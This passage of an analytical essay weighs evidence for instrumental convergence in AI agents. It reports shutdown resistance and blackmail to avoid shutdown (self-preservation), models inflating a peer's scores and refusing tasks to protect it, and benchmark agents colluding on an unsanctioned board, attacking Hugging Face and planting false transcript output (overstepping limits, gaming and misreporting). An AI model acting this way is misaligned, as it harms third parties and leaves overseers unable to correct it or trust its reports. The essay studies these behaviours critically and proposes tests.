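Thorstad reports two further variations from this work, each of which added an explanation to the strongest version of the shutdown instruction. The first added that the model should let itself be shut down by continuing to ask for problems. The second added the reason for the shutdown, which was that people were going to wipe the model out and replace it with a more capable system. Both eliminated resistance in three leading models. An agent that cared a great deal about its own survival should have resisted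 more after the second explanation, so this is good evidence that those models had no survival drive strong enough to outweigh an instruction.

It is much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence. The coffee-fetching robot has no survival drive either, and a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems may likewise be resisting only to complete its task. A clear instruction to accept shutdown removes any misunderstanding, but it also gives the model a second goal, which can outweigh the first. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model misunderstood its original instructions or understood them but gave them too little weight. Misunderstanding seems a poor explanation for the behaviour of Grok 4, which usually kept going even after the researchers told it that shutdown should interrupt its task.

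In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one commenter argued that models do realise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but don't find this compelling enough to override explicit instructions. Another replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task, from general instrumental convergence, where training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. This commenter thought the experiment added little evidence for the general kind.

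That seems right, because the experiment used a single task. To find the general kind, researchers could warn a model of shutdown just after it has solved the last problem, when staying on no longer helps with the task. They could also give the model a goal through training instead of in the prompt, so that the goal and the shutdown instruction come from different sources.

Thorstad accepts that the results support the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. He objects to inferring that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to a catastrophe. Finishing the maths problems would have harmed no one, whereas a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals an agent might have. He also says the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen. That fairly describes the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions, but under the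 original ones the three most capable models resisted nearly every time.

### Blackmail

Thorstad describes a test in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The emails implied that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

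*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry sometimes behaved this way when researchers placed them in fictional dilemmas.

Nobody told Claude 4 to blackmail anyone, and the threat was a sensible way to avoid being shut down. But the scenario also resembles the start of a thriller, with a deadline and a secret held by the only person who can stop the shutdown. A model that had learned from fiction how such scenes continue might write the blackmail note without pursuing any goal.

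Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what the shutdown would mean for the model's goal. An agent that only wants its goal achieved has little reason to stop people from replacing it with a system that has the same goal and is at least as capable. If a model still resorts to blackmail in that case, it must either value its own existence or be acting for some reason unrelated to the goal, such as continuing the story the scenario sets up. Researchers can also compare the results with a scene in which the model learns about the affair but nobody threatens to shut it down.

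In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that stories about AI systems that want to survive and gather resources reveal more about people than about language models. She opens with one that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told, in which GPT-4 hires a human worker to solve a visual puzzle and falsely claims to have a vision impairment. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading" and compares it with the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment.

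Her criticism raises the question of how much of a plan comes from the model and how much from the people who set up the test. In the blackmail test, the researchers wrote the deadline and the affair into the scenario, and the model came up with the threat. The test therefore gives evidence about what the model does with such an opportunity, but not about whether it would look for one.

In response to the role-play explanation, The Next Web (2026) argues that an AI system can do just as much damage when it is only playing an evil AI. That is true, but the explanation still matters for predicting what a system will do next. A system that plays a villain when a scene resembles a thriller may be harmless in a routine accounting job. One that reasons about its goals may be more dangerous in that job, because it has more access and fewer people are watching.

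### A score of zero

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation, according to The Next Web. To get this result, Anthropic wrote training material in which fictional AI characters face similar situations, decide against blackmail and explain which values make it wrong.

Newer models blackmail less, so blackmail is not an unavoidable result of greater ability. Training on different stories also led to different behaviour, which gives some support to the idea that models learn how to act from stories. But the decline in blackmail is also compatible with instrumental convergence. A model that has learned to care about not harming people has a reason to refuse, and Omohundro always allowed that designers could counteract the drives he described.

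A third possibility is that the models learned to behave well in this kind of scenario without changing much elsewhere. They may recognise the test, since researchers and journalists have discussed it widely. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, researchers will observe misbehaviour in only 1% of them, a tenth of the real rate. The experiments with o3 give some reason to take this seriously, because its honesty came to depend heavily on what it believed its grader would reward.

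A low observed rate can also be due to chance. If a model would blackmail someone in 3% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that it won't do so in any of 100 runs.

Researchers can reduce both problems by testing agents in a wide range of unfamiliar situations. A follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog does this with simulated deployments in which a failure could plausibly do harm. The researchers found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a stand-in for a human. They offer these as concrete cases that others can use to develop measurements and safeguards.

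The researchers were searching for failures, so their cases show that such conduct occurs but not how common it is. A search through 3,000 scenarios has a 95% chance of finding a failure that happens in only one scenario out of a thousand. These failures may also have little to do with power. An agent that hides a change to a program might be trying to keep its access, or it might be trying to make its work look finished.

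### Protecting another AI

A model that protects itself may be doing so to complete its task. That explanation fits less well when a model protects a different AI system, as happened in experiments described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). In one experiment, models had to assess a peer that would be shut down if its score fell below a threshold.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash weighed reporting accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted that this would raise the peer's score above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown. The researchers told the models that nobody would monitor their scratch pad, then inferred the models' motives from the notes on it.

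The peer's survival doesn't help a model grade answers accurately, and in this case it gave the model a reason to grade them wrongly. Unless the models expected some later benefit from the peer, protecting it wasn't an instrumental goal. They may have been acting out the loyalty common in human writing, or applying a general aversion to shutting things down. If a model will shield another system that is of no use to it, the same motive might explain some of the resistance to its own shutdown seen in other tests.

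### Starving on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami tested for survival behaviour in language models that had no task. They placed the models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food. The agents lived on a 30 by 30 grid. An agent used 1 unit of energy when it stayed put and 2 when it moved, and died when it had none left. It could collect energy, share it, spend 150 units to reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the available actions but didn't tell the agents to survive.

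When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their population grew exponentially. In another experiment, which capped the population at 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents continued to explore. Few other observations bear on whether a subgoal fades when it stops being useful.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents next to each other, with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They also repeated the trials with a prompt that presented the situation as a game:

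| Model | Attacked, normal prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

One of the attacking agents apologised to its victim and said it needed energy to survive. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials with the normal prompt and in every trial with the game prompt, even though sharing brought its own death closer.

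These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked five times with one prompt and once with the other. If the prompt made no difference and half of the twelve trials contained an attack, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the drop may be partly luck. If it is real, it supports the explanations based on imitation or role-play, because calling the situation a game doesn't change how much energy an agent needs.

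In the last experiment, the agents did have a task, to retrieve treasure. Every model except GPT-4o-mini always retrieved it when the path was safe. When the path led through lethal poison, four of the eight models complied only a third of the time, one 83% of the time, and three always.

This result doesn't fit the thesis very well, although it first looks like a strong case of self-preservation overriding a task. The models that always entered the poison made only about half as much progress as they did on the safe path, so they seem to have died on the way. An agent whose only goal was the treasure therefore had no good option, since it would fail to get the treasure whether it died or stayed alive on the wrong side of the poison. The models that turned back may have valued survival for its own sake, been looking for another way through, or done what people in their training data would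 do. GPT-4o-mini also failed half the time on the safe path, so confusion probably caused some of its failures.

The results for individual models don't suggest a consistent survival drive either. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked a neighbour in half the trials without food, but always walked into the poison when instructed to fetch the treasure. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and always walked into the poison. As in the shutdown test, an instruction could override whatever tendency the models had to stay alive.

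### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody set this up as a test of self-preservation or power-seeking, so the objection that researchers contrived the scenario doesn't apply.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated how the agents behaved and why, using about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI that included the agents' unedited reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings for 7–13 July. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof of success. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but around 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and 700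 of these joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the agents already had a way to work out the answer to any task, but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had originally assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. Greenblatt lists other reasons that agents gave, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials.

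This incident is much closer to what the thesis describes than blackmail in a fictional office scenario. Nobody told the agents to seek access to other computers, and they explained in their reasoning how it would help. Infrastructure and credentials would also be useful for many other goals. However, all the agents had the same kind of final goal, so the incident can't show that agents with different goals would converge on these steps. There was also no comparison group of agents for whom access to Hugging Face would have been useless.

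Reward-seeking and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations here. The agents seem to have wanted a passing score, which is the kind of final goal that reward-seeking describes. Instrumental reasoning then led them to another company's systems as a means to that score. Omohundro's chess robot follows the same pattern.

Confusion also contributed to the attack. Greenblatt says the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for obviously cheating. Had they known otherwise, they could apparently have submitted their answers without attacking Hugging Face. This fits Taylor's warning that AI systems might carry out dangerous actions well before they can judge whether those actions serve a larger plan. The behaviour was still instrumental, because an agent can only act on what it believes will help.

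The agents also did things that a simple version of the thesis wouldn't predict. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Cotra adds that agents often pressed one another to make such sacrifices, and were often eager to help their peers or improve the group's abilities when this didn't particularly help with their own tasks.

Bostrom's version of the thesis can partly explain these sacrifices, because he thought that a program with many copies would have little reason to protect any one of them. But the copies would have to share a goal, such as getting as many agents as possible through the benchmark, whereas each of these agents had its own task to pass. The agents may have learned to cooperate. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so training may have rewarded those that worked together. The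 agents could also have been imitating how people behave in teams. We can't tell which explanation is right from the sacrifices alone.

Some agents tried to falsify the transcripts that investigators later read, which weakens the evidence about the agents' motives. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false output that an agent had planted. Greenblatt reports that all the cases the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests, and that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their main target was the automatic scorer. Cotra points out that the same techniques would affect what a human reviewer sees, and that the investigators can't rule out more extensive falsification, which would have been harder to detect.

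The agents also knew that they were being scored, and some had read the paper that describes the benchmark. They used this knowledge to cheat more carefully, whereas the usual worry is that models that recognise a test will behave well until it is over.

### Did the thesis predict any of this?

People have drawn opposite conclusions about the thesis from the same summer's events. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the concept has been defined very unclearly, perhaps too unclearly to have made any meaningful predictions, and suspects that nobody can fix this. Arepo considers even the best interpretation they can find a much worse guide to AI behaviour than we would want. The post also criticises how AI safety writers have recently used the concept, including in discussing the Hugging Face attack.

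Zvi Mowshowitz had the opposite reaction to the investigators' report. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, he says the events were "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had considered possible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien review the year since a book of the same title argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat, acquired resources and internet access, investigated their own mortality and sacrificed themselves.

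Omohundro argued more than a decade before these tests that a machine built only to win at chess would have a reason to break into computers. Agents with a similarly narrow goal have now done so. His prediction has succeeded more clearly than Arepo's summary suggests, although his robot would break in to get computing power, and most of these agents did so to get information about a scorer.

Arepo's criticism is stronger against Bostrom's whole list. Survival, stable goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources cover so much that almost any step in a long plan could count as one of them. For example, if agents that protect themselves confirm the thesis, and agents that sacrifice their own runs are also consistent with it because they have copies, neither result could have counted against it. Anyone who wants credit for a prediction about survival has to say in advance which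 result they expect.

Tarsney's definitions of weak, strict and absolute convergence are exact, and so are Turner and colleagues' theorems, but applying them to an incident like this one requires further assumptions about what the agents wanted and which outcomes they cared about. Arepo points out that the instrumental convergence thesis belongs to a class of sweeping predictions, made before there was any data, that have rarely succeeded. This is a good reason to begin with low confidence in the thesis, but a weaker reason to discount an observation that matches one of its more specific claims.

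Researchers could make the prediction definite by repeating the benchmark in a secure environment and convincing some of the agents that the scorer accepts any correct answer, however they obtained it. If the agents sought outside access only to fool the scorer, the convinced agents should submit their answers and stop. If they kept collecting credentials, a habit or a desire for access itself would be a better explanation. Running the same comparison on tasks unrelated to hacking would show whether the behaviour depends on this one kind of goal.
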